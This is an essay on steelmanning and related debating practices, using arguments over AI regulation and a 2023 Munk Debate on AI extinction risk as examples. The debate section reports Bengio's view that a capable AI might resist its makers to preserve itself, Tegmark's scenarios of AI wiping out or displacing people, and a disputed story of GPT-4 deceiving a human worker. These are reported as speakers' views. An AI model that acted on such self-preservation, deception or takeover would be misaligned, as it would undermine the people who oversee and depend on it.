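The origin of the word "steelman" is less certain. In 1975 the US Department of Defense circulated Strawman, a draft list of requirements for a new programming language. Criticism from experts led to Woodenman, Tinman and Ironman, and in June 1978 to a final version called Steelman. Wheeler's *Steelman On-Line* reports that one of the critics, Arthur Evans, later learned that the first draft was bad on purpose, because experts who would have ignored a request for advice were happy to point out mistakes. This series may have nothing to do with the later use of the word.

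Word Spy's *steel man*, an entry in an online dictionary of new words, quotes a 2003 forum joke that used the term with a different meaning, about a straw man so big and strong that it would soon become a steel man. The entry's earliest example of the present meaning comes from Luke Muehlhauser's *Better Disagreement*, posted on 24 October 2011 on LessWrong, a forum for "rationalists", people who try to improve how they reason. Muehlhauser defined a steel man as an improved version of someone's argument that is harder to defeat than the original. He probably did not invent the term, since he wrote that people "sometimes" used it. He also quoted an earlier blogger, Black Belt Bayesian, who told anyone interested in truth to "fix your opponents' arguments for them".

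Rationalists were using the word "steelman" by June 2012 at the latest and probably by 2011, though not all of them knew it. On 9 June 2012, Salvatier (2012), in the email *Meetup idea*, suggested "steelmaning" as an exercise for a local group, and one member had to ask what a steelman argument was. This email is firmer evidence than Muehlhauser's definition, which is in a footnote on a web page that he could have edited later. The psychologist Edward Clint, in Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning*, dated the concept too late by tracing it only as far back as late October 2012.

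### What each practice is for, and who judges it

| Practice | Purpose | Who judges success | What the writer may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable reading | To understand an unclear statement | The speaker, or a careful reader if the speaker is absent | Nothing |
| Faithful paraphrase | To show opponents that you have understood them, and to agree on what you will answer | The opponent | Clearer wording |
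| Passing the Ideological Turing Test | To show that you know how holders of a view think | Holders of the view, who do not know which statement is yours | Anything a real holder might say |
| Steelmanning | To test your own position | You, and then anyone else who has to answer it | Better premises and evidence |

Suppose someone says, "We should pause AI." A charitable listener assumes they mean the most powerful new models and not spam filters. A listener who adds a plan for inspecting data centres, which the speaker never mentioned, is steelmanning. As Clint explains, charity means choosing between plausible meanings of an ambiguous statement, while steelmanning means editing the argument even when its meaning is clear. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*, suggests a simple test for charity, asking whether the speaker would agree that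 the interpretation is what they meant.

A faithful paraphrase has to satisfy the opponent. Sunstein (2026), in *The Ethics of Argument (with special reference to the Rapoport Rules)*, thinks the most natural defence of Rapoport's rules is that they show respect for the person one criticises. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that scholars almost never follow the first rule and that doing so may often not be worth the effort, but that it saves a great deal of time for outsiders who want a quick impression of a debate.

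To pass the Ideological Turing Test, a writer has to answer questions the opponent never discussed, so a good paraphrase is not enough. Caplan (2011) wrote that he might fail by misjudging the political mood, choosing words that liberals no longer used, or arguing at length for something that real believers take for granted. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried an informal version by writing a defence of liberalism, and most readers were not convinced. He explained why in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011). Readers knew in advance that he was a libertarian, which made the test unfair. But he had also left out the harsh rhetoric that many real liberals use, picked issues on which he thought the liberal case was strong, and imitated the kind of liberal most like himself, one who respects mainstream economics.

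Somin's polite and careful essay might have made a decent steelman. Real believers use weak arguments along with strong ones, so an imitator who removes all the weak ones may be recognized as an imitator. A writer imitating a follower of effective accelerationism might have to include the "will of the universe", while a writer steelmanning faster AI development would leave it out.

People disagree about who should judge a steelman. A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2011 post thought that opponents would have to admit it was stronger than anything they could have come up with. A commenter on *Dangers of steelmanning* thought the opponents' opinion did not matter, because steelmanning is meant to benefit the person doing it. Each is right about a different use. A steelman that the opponent rejects can still expose a hole in your own position, but it would be wrong to present it as the opponent's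 view.

### A procedure

The four practices can be combined in five steps.

1. Quote the claim. Copy the opponent's own words and write down separately what they want done.

2. List the premises, including those the opponent left unsaid. To find a missing one, imagine that everything on the list is true and ask whether the conclusion could still be false.

3. Repair the weakest premise. Choose the one an informed critic would attack first, and narrow it or find better evidence for it. Keep a note of each change, because these are the places where the steelman may no longer be the opponent's argument.

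4. Test the result on someone who holds the view. "What would you change?" is a better question than "Is this fair?", which invites a polite yes. For a stricter test, mix your statement with several by real holders and ask other holders to find the impostor.

5. Answer it. Reply first to the version the holder accepted. If your steelman is stronger, present it as your own and answer that too.

Speakers can practise by writing opening statements for both sides. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity* describes a law professor's exam question that requires this. Students are graded on the worse of their two arguments, so they gain nothing by neglecting the side they dislike.

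### "Regulation hands the lead to China"

The weak version of the argument about competition with China is that any rule for AI companies means China wins, so there should be no rules. This is easy to refute, because China regulates its own AI companies and a rule that protects whistleblowers would hardly slow anyone down.

The original sentence depends on at least five premises:

- Leading in AI gives a country important military or economic power.
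- The American lead is short enough to lose.
- Regulation would slow American developers by enough to lose it.
- China would not slow down as well.
- Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that regulation prevents.

The third is the weakest, because "regulation" covers everything from a reporting form to a ban. The repair is to limit it to rules that delay the training or release of the most capable models. The fourth also needs support, since two governments could agree to slow down together. An accelerationist can reply that neither could yet check whether the other was keeping its word. The steelman then runs:

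"A licence or a pause could delay the best American models by months. If the American lead is also only months, and nobody can verify that Chinese developers have stopped, the delay may only change who builds the dangerous systems first. AI also helps build better AI, so the country that falls behind may never catch up. Until both sides can verify an agreement, the United States should avoid rules that cause long delays."

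A version that many holders would recognise sounds different:

"America has to win the AI race. Beijing will not wait while Washington writes rules for a technology it does not understand. Those rules will protect the big companies and drive out the start-ups that keep us ahead. Whoever leads will set the standards for the world, and I want the leader to be a free country."

| | Steelman | Version holders would recognise |
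|---|---|---|
| Main reason | The lead is short and nobody can verify a pause | Free countries should lead, and regulators do more harm than good |
| Safety rules that cost little time | Acceptable | Often unwelcome, as a first step towards heavier ones |
| A verified agreement with China | Would remove the objection | China would cheat |
| Danger from advanced AI | Real | Often exaggerated |

An advocate of caution could answer the steelman by showing that a particular safety test takes two weeks, or by designing a way to verify a pause. Neither would do much to persuade someone who distrusts regulators on principle. The debate with that person should be about whether regulators can be competent and whether rules favour large firms.

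### "It could kill everyone, so stop"

The weak version says that people must ban anything that might conceivably kill everyone. Few technologies would survive that rule.

The argument needs several more premises. The danger must be likely enough to matter, and developers must be unable to remove it while they continue to build. A stop must reduce the danger, which requires other countries to stop too. The reduction must also outweigh the benefits people lose by waiting. Finally, the argument must specify what should stop.

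The weakest point is the step from "could" to "stop", because a mere possibility does not show that waiting would do more good than harm. A rough calculation can repair it. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, generously to the accelerationist, that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. So, on average, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 4 points. The calculation counts only people alive today, so anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

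The steelman becomes:

"Nobody knows how to control an AI more capable than all of us, and a failure might be permanent. Governments should jointly ban superintelligence but leave narrower medical tools alone. The ban should last as long as each further year of safety research reduces the risk enough to outweigh the lives lost because of the delay, and that reduction does not have to be large."

Someone who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* might recognise this version more readily:

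"A few companies are trying to build something smarter than all of humanity, and they admit they do not know how to control it. We would get only one try. Nobody asked the rest of us if we wanted to take that risk. They should not be allowed to build it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it."

The steelman turns the argument into a comparison of expected deaths. If another year of research reduced the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, that comparison would favor governments letting the companies go ahead. The signatory would still object that a private company has no right to gamble with other people's lives, and would want public consent. Other advocates of caution think disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, so they might find it absurd to debate fractions of a percentage point. An accelerationist who answered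 only the calculation would persuade neither the signatory nor these other advocates, and would be wrong to conclude that they were ignoring the evidence.

### How a restatement goes wrong

Both repairs moved the argument towards the other camp. The steelman about China accepts some safety rules, and the steelman for stopping allows superintelligence once further delay causes more deaths than it prevents. This is common because the quickest way to make a claim easier to defend is to claim less. A restater can keep doing this until "stop" means "proceed carefully" and the two sides seem to agree. The note from step 1 is a safeguard against this. If the restated argument no longer supports what the opponent wants done, the restater has softened the conclusion.

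The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call one form of this an "iron man", in which someone makes a position they favour look far more reasonable than it is. In their example, which Clint retells, a woman describes the hateful signs that members of the Westboro Baptist Church carried outside a synagogue. Her friend replies that the church is really suggesting that the nation's fate depends on its moral fibre, which is easier to defend but was not the message on the signs.

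Someone restating an argument can also add a premise that the opponent rejects. *Dangers of steelmanning* gives the example of an ancient Roman who travels to the present and reads an article in favour of higher unemployment benefits. Its author argues from equality, which makes no sense to the Roman. He tries to be charitable and decides that the benefits would display the might of the state and please Annona, the goddess of the Roman grain dole. He now finds the proposal reasonable, but he has learned nothing about why its author supports it. He may also conclude that modern people share his religion.

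An advocate of caution makes the Roman's mistake by restating the accelerationist case as "faster progress will give safety researchers better models to study". Some accelerationists do say this, but it is no reason for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. An accelerationist makes the same mistake by saying that safety rules are good because they build public trust and so speed up adoption. One test for such a premise is whether the opponent would be troubled if someone refuted it. If not, it was never part of their case. The calculation of expected deaths fails this test with anyone whose objection is about consent. *Dangers of steelmanning* describes the same habit among rationalists, who often recast other people's arguments in terms of consequences.

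Charity can even make an argument easier to dismiss. The law professor at The Volokh Conspiracy describes readers who find a judge's reasoning odd, charitably attribute it to the judge's political philosophy, and then reject the reasoning because they reject the philosophy. In a debate on AI, someone might say that a venture capitalist's warning about regulation reflects sincere libertarian beliefs. That may be true, but someone without those beliefs could give the same warning, and opponents still have to answer it.

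The clearest sign that a restatement has failed is the opponent saying, "That is not my view." The restater should then ask which sentence is wrong, correct it and try again before criticising anything. Sometimes the opponent objects because an accurate summary has exposed a consequence they dislike. An accelerationist who wants no advance restrictions at all may object when told that this includes models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The restater can then quote the opponent's own words and ask which exception they would make. If they name one, their position becomes clearer.

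## Whether steelmanning works

A speaker who is told "That is not my view" can correct the restatement and continue. But some prominent people in the AI dispute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, would rather nobody tried to improve their arguments. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

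Defenders of steelmanning say it might help a debater understand the other side better, earn more of its trust, or reach truer beliefs. A debater can gain one of these benefits without the others. A lawyer can understand an opponent perfectly without trusting them, and two friends can talk each other into the same mistake. The arguments about steelmanning mostly concern understanding and truth, while the experiments cover all three benefits, some more thoroughly than others.

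### Being understood or being improved upon

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected objections to steelmanning in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He calls steelmanning "a useful niche skill" that helps people think of arguments they would have missed. In most disagreements, though, he would have people try to learn about the subject, look for cruxes and try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Test (ITT). His version of the test relies less on acting than Bryan Caplan's. He wants people to describe an opponent's beliefs and reasoning correctly, but doesn't care whether they can imitate the jargon.

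Bensinger's main argument is that what a person believes is a question of fact. Anyone who credits a person with a more sensible belief than they hold is wrong about that fact, and will find it harder to notice the person's mistakes or understand their actions. He is harsher about "charity", because people use the word both for being friendly and for having accurate beliefs about others. Debaters can also call an argument uncharitable to avoid answering it when it makes their conclusion sound absurd.

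Yudkowsky, whom Bensinger quotes at length, wrote in 2016 that steelmanning "is not a tool of understanding and communication". He thinks it suits someone who has met an idea only in a garbled form. For example, a person who has read one bad newspaper article about the dangers of AI should imagine what an intelligent believer might say before dismissing the subject. This is unnecessary when an intelligent believer is there to ask. Yudkowsky added in 2017 that the supposed improvement usually turns out weaker than the original argument.

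His own position shows what can go wrong. He argues that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals nobody intended and that people could not stop it. A listener who finds this far-fetched might "improve" it into a warning that terrorists will use AI to make pathogens. The listener can now agree that AI is dangerous, but the remedy for that threat is to screen customers and guard the model against theft, which would do nothing about a system its own developers cannot control.

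Yudkowsky does allow two uses of a steelman in conversation. A speaker can say, "On my assumptions, the most plausible argument near yours is this one," which reveals the speaker's assumptions. Or a speaker can accept the other person's claim for a different reason and ask whether that is enough to move on. The other person may refuse because the original reason matters later in the argument, as Yudkowsky would have to in the example about terrorists.

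### The reply from truth-seeking

Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, thinks Bensinger has it backwards. He argues that people who argue in order to learn are interested in an opponent's beliefs mainly as a source of information about the world. Davis admits he could not pass an Ideological Turing Test for Islam or extrasensory perception. He thinks this is fine, because he already has strong reasons to doubt both and not enough time to study them.

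He also does not want his critics to have to pass a test on his views before they criticise him, since that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. This is a real drawback in the AI dispute. A virologist may spot an error in an argument about engineered pathogens without having read anything about AI alignment, and she would stay quiet if she had to pass a test on alignment first.

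Davis sees steelmanning as something curious people do anyway. If someone raises a faulty objection to his ideas, and a repaired version would expose a weakness in them, he learns about the weakness only by repairing the objection. He compares this to programming, where people routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own. Yudkowsky thinks people should come up with better arguments by themselves, without bringing the other person into it. Davis replies that people often try this and fail, and that a flawed suggestion from someone who knows different things may be just what they need.

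The comparison with programming is slightly too favorable to steelmanning. A programmer can run the altered code to see whether it works, but someone who alters an argument about superintelligence has no such check and may mistake a more familiar argument for a better one. Davis concedes that people sometimes make an argument worse while believing they have improved it, and says they should then try the Ideological Turing Test first. He would also ask an opponent who persistently misrepresents him to repeat what he said in their own words. He regards both as remedies for a conversation that has already gone wrong.

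In a later comment, Davis complained that the rationalists had reversed their own advice. In 2008, Black Belt Bayesian advised people to fix their opponents' arguments, but by 2017 Yudkowsky was announcing that he and Karnofsky were both on record against steelmanning people. Davis found it odd that the rationalists now cited two authorities instead of giving an argument.

One reader of the exchange suggested that people should steelman positions but let individuals speak for themselves. This resolves much of the disagreement, because someone deciding whether governments should license AI training needs the best arguments on both sides, whoever thought of them, while someone negotiating with Yudkowsky needs to know what Yudkowsky thinks. Another reader asked how anybody could steelman ideas they did not understand. Someone who did not understand Yoshua Bengio's case for licensing could still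 build a good one from scratch, but could not honestly claim to have improved on his.

The remaining disagreement is about which situation is more common, and that depends on the setting. Bensinger's advice takes almost no effort to follow on a panel where the opponent is present, while Davis's suits a researcher working through articles by people who will never reply.

### The audience

Bensinger and Davis mostly have in mind people talking to each other, but the economist Noah Smith worries about the audience. An editor at the *Washington Post* asked him to write a series making the strongest case for Donald Trump's economic proposals, on the theory that readers would then trust his criticism more. He refused, and explained why on his blog, Noahpinion.

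Smith's first reason is that a critic is a poor guide to the best version of an idea. He opposes mass deportation, and the best honest argument he could make for it is that law and order must sometimes take precedence. Supporters would think he was offering a weak argument to hide their good ones. He could also argue that deportation would make it politically easier to admit more legal immigrants, but many supporters don't want more legal immigrants. He concluded that a newspaper that wants the best case for a policy should not ask an opponent to write it. Mill would have agreed, and an organiser can act on the point by inviting someone who believes in the position.

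A writer can avoid this weakness by arguing like a defence lawyer, as persuasively as possible whatever they believe. Smith considers that dishonest, and he thinks it easily turns into "sanewashing", making an extreme or incoherent position look reasonable. The danger is greatest when the audience cannot compare the polished version with the original. Suppose a columnist explains a company's opposition to a safety bill by describing the burden on start-ups, when the company's lobbyists have talked only about its legal liability. Readers will think better of the company than its own words justify. The columnist can prevent this by printing the company's argument next to the improved one.

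Smith accepts that steelmanning can be fruitful in a group where everyone argues in good faith and wants the truth. He also thinks it may sometimes help persuade one person in private, but treats that as a question for research.

### Evidence on understanding

Several teams have tested whether people can state views they reject. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 people in Britain, with equal numbers on each side of the debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing which side had written them. A reason written for the opposing side passed if people on that side agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with reasons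 from their own side.

About 71% of the imitations on veganism passed, compared with 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines. Neither side was clearly better at imitating the other. People who often read about the subject, or often discussed it with opponents, did no better than anyone else.

When vegans wrote reasons for not being vegan, only 32% of non-vegans' ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", compared with 71% when non-vegans wrote reasons for being vegan and vegans rated them. This gap may overstate how much worse the vegans understood their opponents, because non-vegans were also lukewarm about the reasons that other non-vegans gave. A similar test of accelerationists and advocates of caution should therefore start by collecting genuine statements from people on each side and measuring how much they agree with each other.

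The researchers helped the imitators a little by rewriting every reason in the first person and removing insults. For example, a remark about "idiots" who expect a vaccine to make them magnetic became a plain statement of that expectation. These edits were necessary to keep raters from guessing who had written what, but they also mean that the scores measure whether people know their opponents' reasons but not whether they can express them without sneering.

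In 2019, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols had 902 Americans write at least 100 words explaining why they were Democrats or Republicans (*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 2024). Half had to pretend to belong to the other party, and everyone could earn a bonus by convincing most readers. Another 746 people then read 16 statements each and tried to pick out the fakes, also for a bonus. They did no better than chance, even with statements that claimed to come from their own party. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did.

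A statistical model distinguished real statements from fake ones about 70% of the time, so the imitations differed from the originals in ways that human readers missed. Unlike the judges in Caplan's proposal, the readers also couldn't ask questions, which would have made the test much harder for the imitators. Someone who has read two articles might write a convincing paragraph about the danger of superintelligence but be unable to explain why developers couldn't simply switch the system off.

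One experiment provides contrary evidence. In *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) offered American partisans an incentive to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare. Mastroianni and colleagues report that people were not good at speaking for the other side. They suggest that health care may be a harder subject, or that listing arguments may be harder than writing a whole statement. Brand's participants also listed reasons and did well, so the format alone cannot explain the result.

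On familiar subjects, then, many people can already give their opponents' usual reasons, which leaves less for a restating exercise to teach them. AI may be different, because few people outside the field have heard an accelerationist argue that regulators know too little to regulate it, whereas most Americans have heard Democrats and Republicans for years. These studies also measured an existing ability without training anyone to improve it.

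None of these studies tested steelmanning. Brand and colleagues avoided asking for the best reason for the opposing view because they wanted to find out whether people knew the reasons their opponents actually give.

### Evidence on trust

According to Rapoport's rules, critics who restate a view fairly will get a better hearing. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, tested part of this claim in three experiments. Participants read exchanges between two speakers about giving to charity, in which one speaker restated the other's position accurately before replying, distorted it, or did not restate it. Participants considered speakers who distorted the opposing position less trustworthy and less reasonable.

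A speaker who wants the audience's trust therefore has a reason to avoid straw men. The finding does not show that steelmen earn extra trust, because Younis compared distorted versions of an opponent's argument with accurate ones and did not test strengthened ones. He also asked onlookers, and an opponent may react differently. Karnofsky's complaint is about how it feels to have someone improve your argument.

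Straw man arguments may still work on an inattentive audience. Younis describes a 2009 experiment by Bizer and colleagues in which people chose between two fictional candidates for office. A straw man argument helped a candidate running in a distant state but made no difference for one running in the participant's own state. People who had less at stake probably read less carefully. Organisers have more need of a moderator who corrects distortions when the audience has come to be entertained than when it will have to live with the policy.

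In 2020 Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues trained an algorithm to recognise "conversational receptiveness", meaning language that shows a willingness to engage with opposing views. Writers score well if they acknowledge what the other person said, hedge their own claims, mention points of agreement and phrase things positively. Wikipedia editors who wrote receptive posts drew fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In an experiment, people who followed a short recipe based on the algorithm seemed more persuasive and better partners for future work. Among government officials discussing contentious policies, the algorithm and the conversation partners identified who was receptive, but the officials judged their own receptiveness poorly.

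This is probably the best evidence that a debater can earn an opponent's goodwill with a technique that takes minutes to learn. But the technique concerns tone, which is separate from accuracy. A speaker can say "I see why you worry about this" and then misdescribe the worry, or restate it accurately in a contemptuous voice.

Arguing for the other side might also make people like their opponents more. Brand and colleagues found that participants who passed their test thought better of the other camp, but the difference was often small. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under one pass mark rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under another pass mark, which allowed for how much people who really held the view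 agreed, the figures were 58% and 56%. The correlation also cannot show which came first, because people who already respect their opponents may make more effort to describe them fairly.

*The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) reports an experiment with 203 students that could separate cause from effect. The researchers asked the students about contentious policies such as abortion law, then randomly assigned each to argue for their own side or the opposing one. Some debated a partner in an anonymous chat after 25 minutes of preparation, and others only wrote. Participants earned the most if judges later decided that they had the best argument and were not pretending.

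Right after arguing for the other side, about 60% of those who had done so in writing felt warmer towards someone who disagreed with them, compared with roughly 45% of those who had done so in a debate. About two weeks later, the share had fallen to 38% among the writers but was close to half among the debaters. The researchers conclude that debating made the goodwill last.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The writing groups had only 50 students, who took part in autumn 2024, around the presidential election, whereas all the debates took place in the previous academic year. Students were randomly assigned a side to argue, but they were not randomly assigned to write or debate. At the later survey, the researchers also found no reliable difference between students who had debated for the other side and those who had debated for their own. An anonymous and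 civil conversation with an opponent may explain much of the effect, whichever side people argued.

### Evidence on truer beliefs

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports the two oldest relevant experiments, which had 150 participants in total. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it does not. Without help, people tend to find flaws in the study they dislike and finish more confident than they began. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. In the other experiment, participants chose questions to ask a stranger to check an impression of that person's character, a task in which people usually look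 for confirmation.

In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. People who mean to be fair generally believe they already are, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Considering the opposite gives them a specific question to answer. For example, an accelerationist who reads a small study finding that an AI model gave novices little help with making a pathogen can ask whether she would have accepted so small a sample if the model had helped them a great deal.

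Holding two pieces of evidence to the same standard is similar to steelmanning but easier, because it does not require inventing an argument for anyone. Lord and colleagues showed in their death penalty experiment that it made people less biased. This should make their beliefs more accurate over time, though nobody in the experiment knew the right answer.

People who build a whole case for the other side may come to believe some of it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied this among 473 experienced debaters at four international tournaments, two of them online, where organisers assigned sides at random. One motion was whether developing countries should put investment in future technologies ahead of traditional industries. After the debaters had prepared their assigned side, but before they spoke, the researchers asked them about facts relevant to the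 motion and paid them for accuracy.

On a scale of 0 to 100, debaters assigned to support the motion held factual beliefs about 7 points more favourable to it than debaters assigned to oppose it. The gap was about 5 points after an hour of argument in which everyone heard the other side. The online appendix by Schwardmann and colleagues reports that it was still about 4 points on the second day of the online tournaments. Debaters also became more confident in the merits of their assigned side, but their willingness to give money to charities associated with that side changed little. Paying ten times as much for accurate answers did not remove the effect on beliefs.

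A gap of 7 points is modest, amounting to three or four points per side if both moved equally. It is also worrying, because the difference in belief came from a coin toss. The facts were the same for everyone, so at most one side could have moved closer to them. For debate organisers, this means that speakers who have just spent a week preparing one side will probably arrive more convinced of it than when they accepted the invitation.

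A steelmanner hopes that arguing for the other side will counter their own bias. Suppose an advocate of caution puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, spends an afternoon writing the best accelerationist case, and lowers her estimate to 16%. She is now closer to the truth only if the right figure is below 18%. In general, a shift towards the other side makes someone more accurate only if their original error favoured their own side and was more than half the size of the shift. Steelmanning will therefore usually help someone with a strong bias but make someone who was already about right less accurate, and neither can tell from the exercise which of the two they are.

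Schwardmann's debaters wanted to win with the case they were building, while a steelmanner usually plans to refute it. The researchers estimated that thinking of more arguments for one's own side explained only about 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, though this estimate depends on strong statistical assumptions. If the wish to persuade explains much of the rest, people who build a steelman only to refute it may persuade themselves less.

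The students in the experiment by Gamba and colleagues also had something to win, and many of them changed their opinion of the policy. The table shows the average change on a five-point scale. Positive numbers mean a move towards the opposing view or the middle.

| What students did | Change right after | Change about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the other side | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Debated for the other side | 0.61 | 0.50 |
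| Debated for their own side | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Wrote for their own side | 0.12 | −0.06 |

Writing for the other side moved students' opinions by most of a point, and much of the change remained two weeks later. Students whom the judges found convincing did not change more than the rest, so making the attempt seems to matter more than doing it well. Debating for one's own side moved opinions slightly toward the opposing view on average, rather than hardening them as critics of adversarial formats might have expected. As a result, after two weeks the difference between debating for the opposite side and debating for one's own was too small to distinguish from chance.

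These figures show that people became more moderate. Much of the disagreement about abortion is about values, so there may be no correct answer for them to approach. There is a correct answer to how likely an AI model is to escape its developers' control, but it isn't necessarily in the middle, so more moderate views may not be more accurate.

### Steelmen written by AI, and steelmanning about AI

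Language models can now write a competent opposing case in seconds, which removes most of the work of steelmanning but may also remove most of the benefit. The students who argued for the other side had to find its arguments themselves, while someone who reads a finished steelman does not. But a model has no career or reputation invested in either camp, so Smith's objection that critics make poor advocates might not apply to it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on steelmen written by AI, so it is unclear which of these effects matters more.

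*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a survey of how social scientists use language models, describes two tests of AI in related roles. Argyle and colleagues found that help from a model made political conversations more civil and improved mutual understanding. Tessler and colleagues found that discussions with an AI mediator helped people engage with dissenting views and brought groups closer to consensus. In both studies the model worked on what participants had said, so the results are better evidence that AI can mediate between people than that it can write opposing arguments.

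Gamba and colleagues suggest that a model could play the opponent in their exercise. They found no sign that debating partners changed their minds together, which suggests that the choice of partner matters little. A model might be less reliable as the judge of an Ideological Turing Test. When Mastroianni and colleagues gave ChatGPT their statements in May 2024, it accepted fakes as real even more often than people did. Current models are far more capable, so an organiser would have to repeat the check with one before drawing any conclusion.

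No study seems to have tested steelmanning on AI policy with human writers either, although organisers already use it there and one format, the Anti-Debate, devotes a round to it. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could recruit people who disagree about licensing frontier models and randomly assign some to write the strongest case for the other side, some to restate an opponent's case faithfully, and some to write their own case. Another group could read a steelman written by a model. People who hold each view would then say whether they recognised it in the writing, and opponents would say how much they trusted the writer after a short conversation. Before and after the exercise, everyone would also forecast questions about AI due to resolve within a year, so researchers could check whether those who changed their minds had moved in the right direction.

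## Live debates before an audience

Steelmanning an argument helps an opponent, but a speaker on stage is trying to beat that opponent, often in front of an audience that will vote on the result. These votes are easy to misread, even though they look like hard evidence of what a debate achieved. The best-known vote on AI also went wrong on the night.

### The format and the organiser's choices

In an Oxford-style debate, the audience votes on the motion before and after hearing both sides. *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?*, a public event on the website Meetup, had a typical plan. Listeners would first vote for, against or undecided. Each panellist would speak for seven minutes and then take questions from the audience and challenges from the other panellists. After two-minute closing statements, the listeners would vote again.

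After choosing a clear motion, an organiser still has to decide how much each side must prove. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and someone who thinks the chance is 90% can both honestly vote that it "poses an existential threat". A motion that sets a probability threshold, such as "AI is more likely than not to cause a catastrophe this century", would put them on opposite sides.

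With two speakers on each side, the audience hears more arguments, but partners may reject the motion for incompatible reasons. A one-on-one debate is easier to follow but depends more on each speaker's skill.

If the side with more votes at the end wins, a popular position can win without persuading anyone. Most organisers therefore give the victory to the side that gains more votes, but this creates other problems. Suppose an audience starts with 40% for, 30% against and 30% undecided, and ends with 50% for, 45% against and 5% undecided. The opponents gained 15 points and the supporters 10, so the opponents win, although they are still behind and may not have converted a single supporter. A partisan can also cheat by voting for the other side before the debate and for their own side afterwards.

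### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debate on whether AI poses an existential threat sold out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023, with Bengio and Tegmark in favour and LeCun and Mitchell against. The speakers each had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, then argued freely for about 40 minutes before closing. The fullest account is von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Von Wendt does public outreach on the dangers of AI and admits he was heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark.

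The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four beforehand for The Hub, a Canadian news site. Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe people out. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests, much as people have driven species extinct by cutting down forests for money. A murderous person might tell an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. Or machines might outcompete humans. Companies with AI chief executives and armies with AI generals would beat those without them, until eventually people controlled nothing and were of no use to machines.

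Bengio stressed how little anyone knew. He said superhuman AI might be three years away or thirty, but people should start preparing either way, given how little they had done about climate change in decades. He also explained why a machine with no malice might resist its makers. Almost any goal is easier to reach if you survive, so a capable system might try to preserve itself and control its surroundings to do what people had asked.

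LeCun saw safety as an engineering problem. He argued that nobody had yet invented the design that would lead to human-level AI, so asking how to make it safe was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. He expected engineers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, improve them gradually, give them no desire to dominate, and not to build any they could not make safe. He also expected good people to have more powerful AI than criminals, because good people outnumber criminals and have more money.

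On stage, Mitchell called her opponents' fears "ungrounded speculations". She argued that existing AI systems have no desires or agency and that the press exaggerates what they can do. Newspapers had reported that the language model GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him. She had looked into the story and found that a person had suggested using a worker and typed everything in. She thought misuse by bad actors was the only plausible route to catastrophe, but that society had too many layers of protection for such misuse to succeed.

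LeCun and Mitchell were therefore defending different positions. Von Wendt speculates that this helped them, because LeCun seemed like a moderate between Mitchell and the other side. The difference made the debate harder to learn from, on top of the confusions that Steven Byrnes identified. Listeners who rejected the motion because of LeCun's argument were trusting engineers to solve a hard problem, while those who rejected it because of Mitchell's did not think there was a problem yet.

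In the interviews, Griffiths also asked the speakers which opposing argument they took most seriously. LeCun replied that the language models of the time were "intrinsically unsafe", so anyone who believed they would reach human-level intelligence just by growing larger should expect unsafe machines. He did not believe that growth alone would be enough, and he bet that better designs would replace those models within five years. That forecast is close to a crux, because LeCun's confidence rested partly on it, and Bengio and Tegmark could have made it the centre of the debate. The bet runs until June 2028, and the leading AI companies have so far kept building on language models.

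### The count

At the start, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. In a separate question, 92% said the debate might change their minds. Griffiths called this extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

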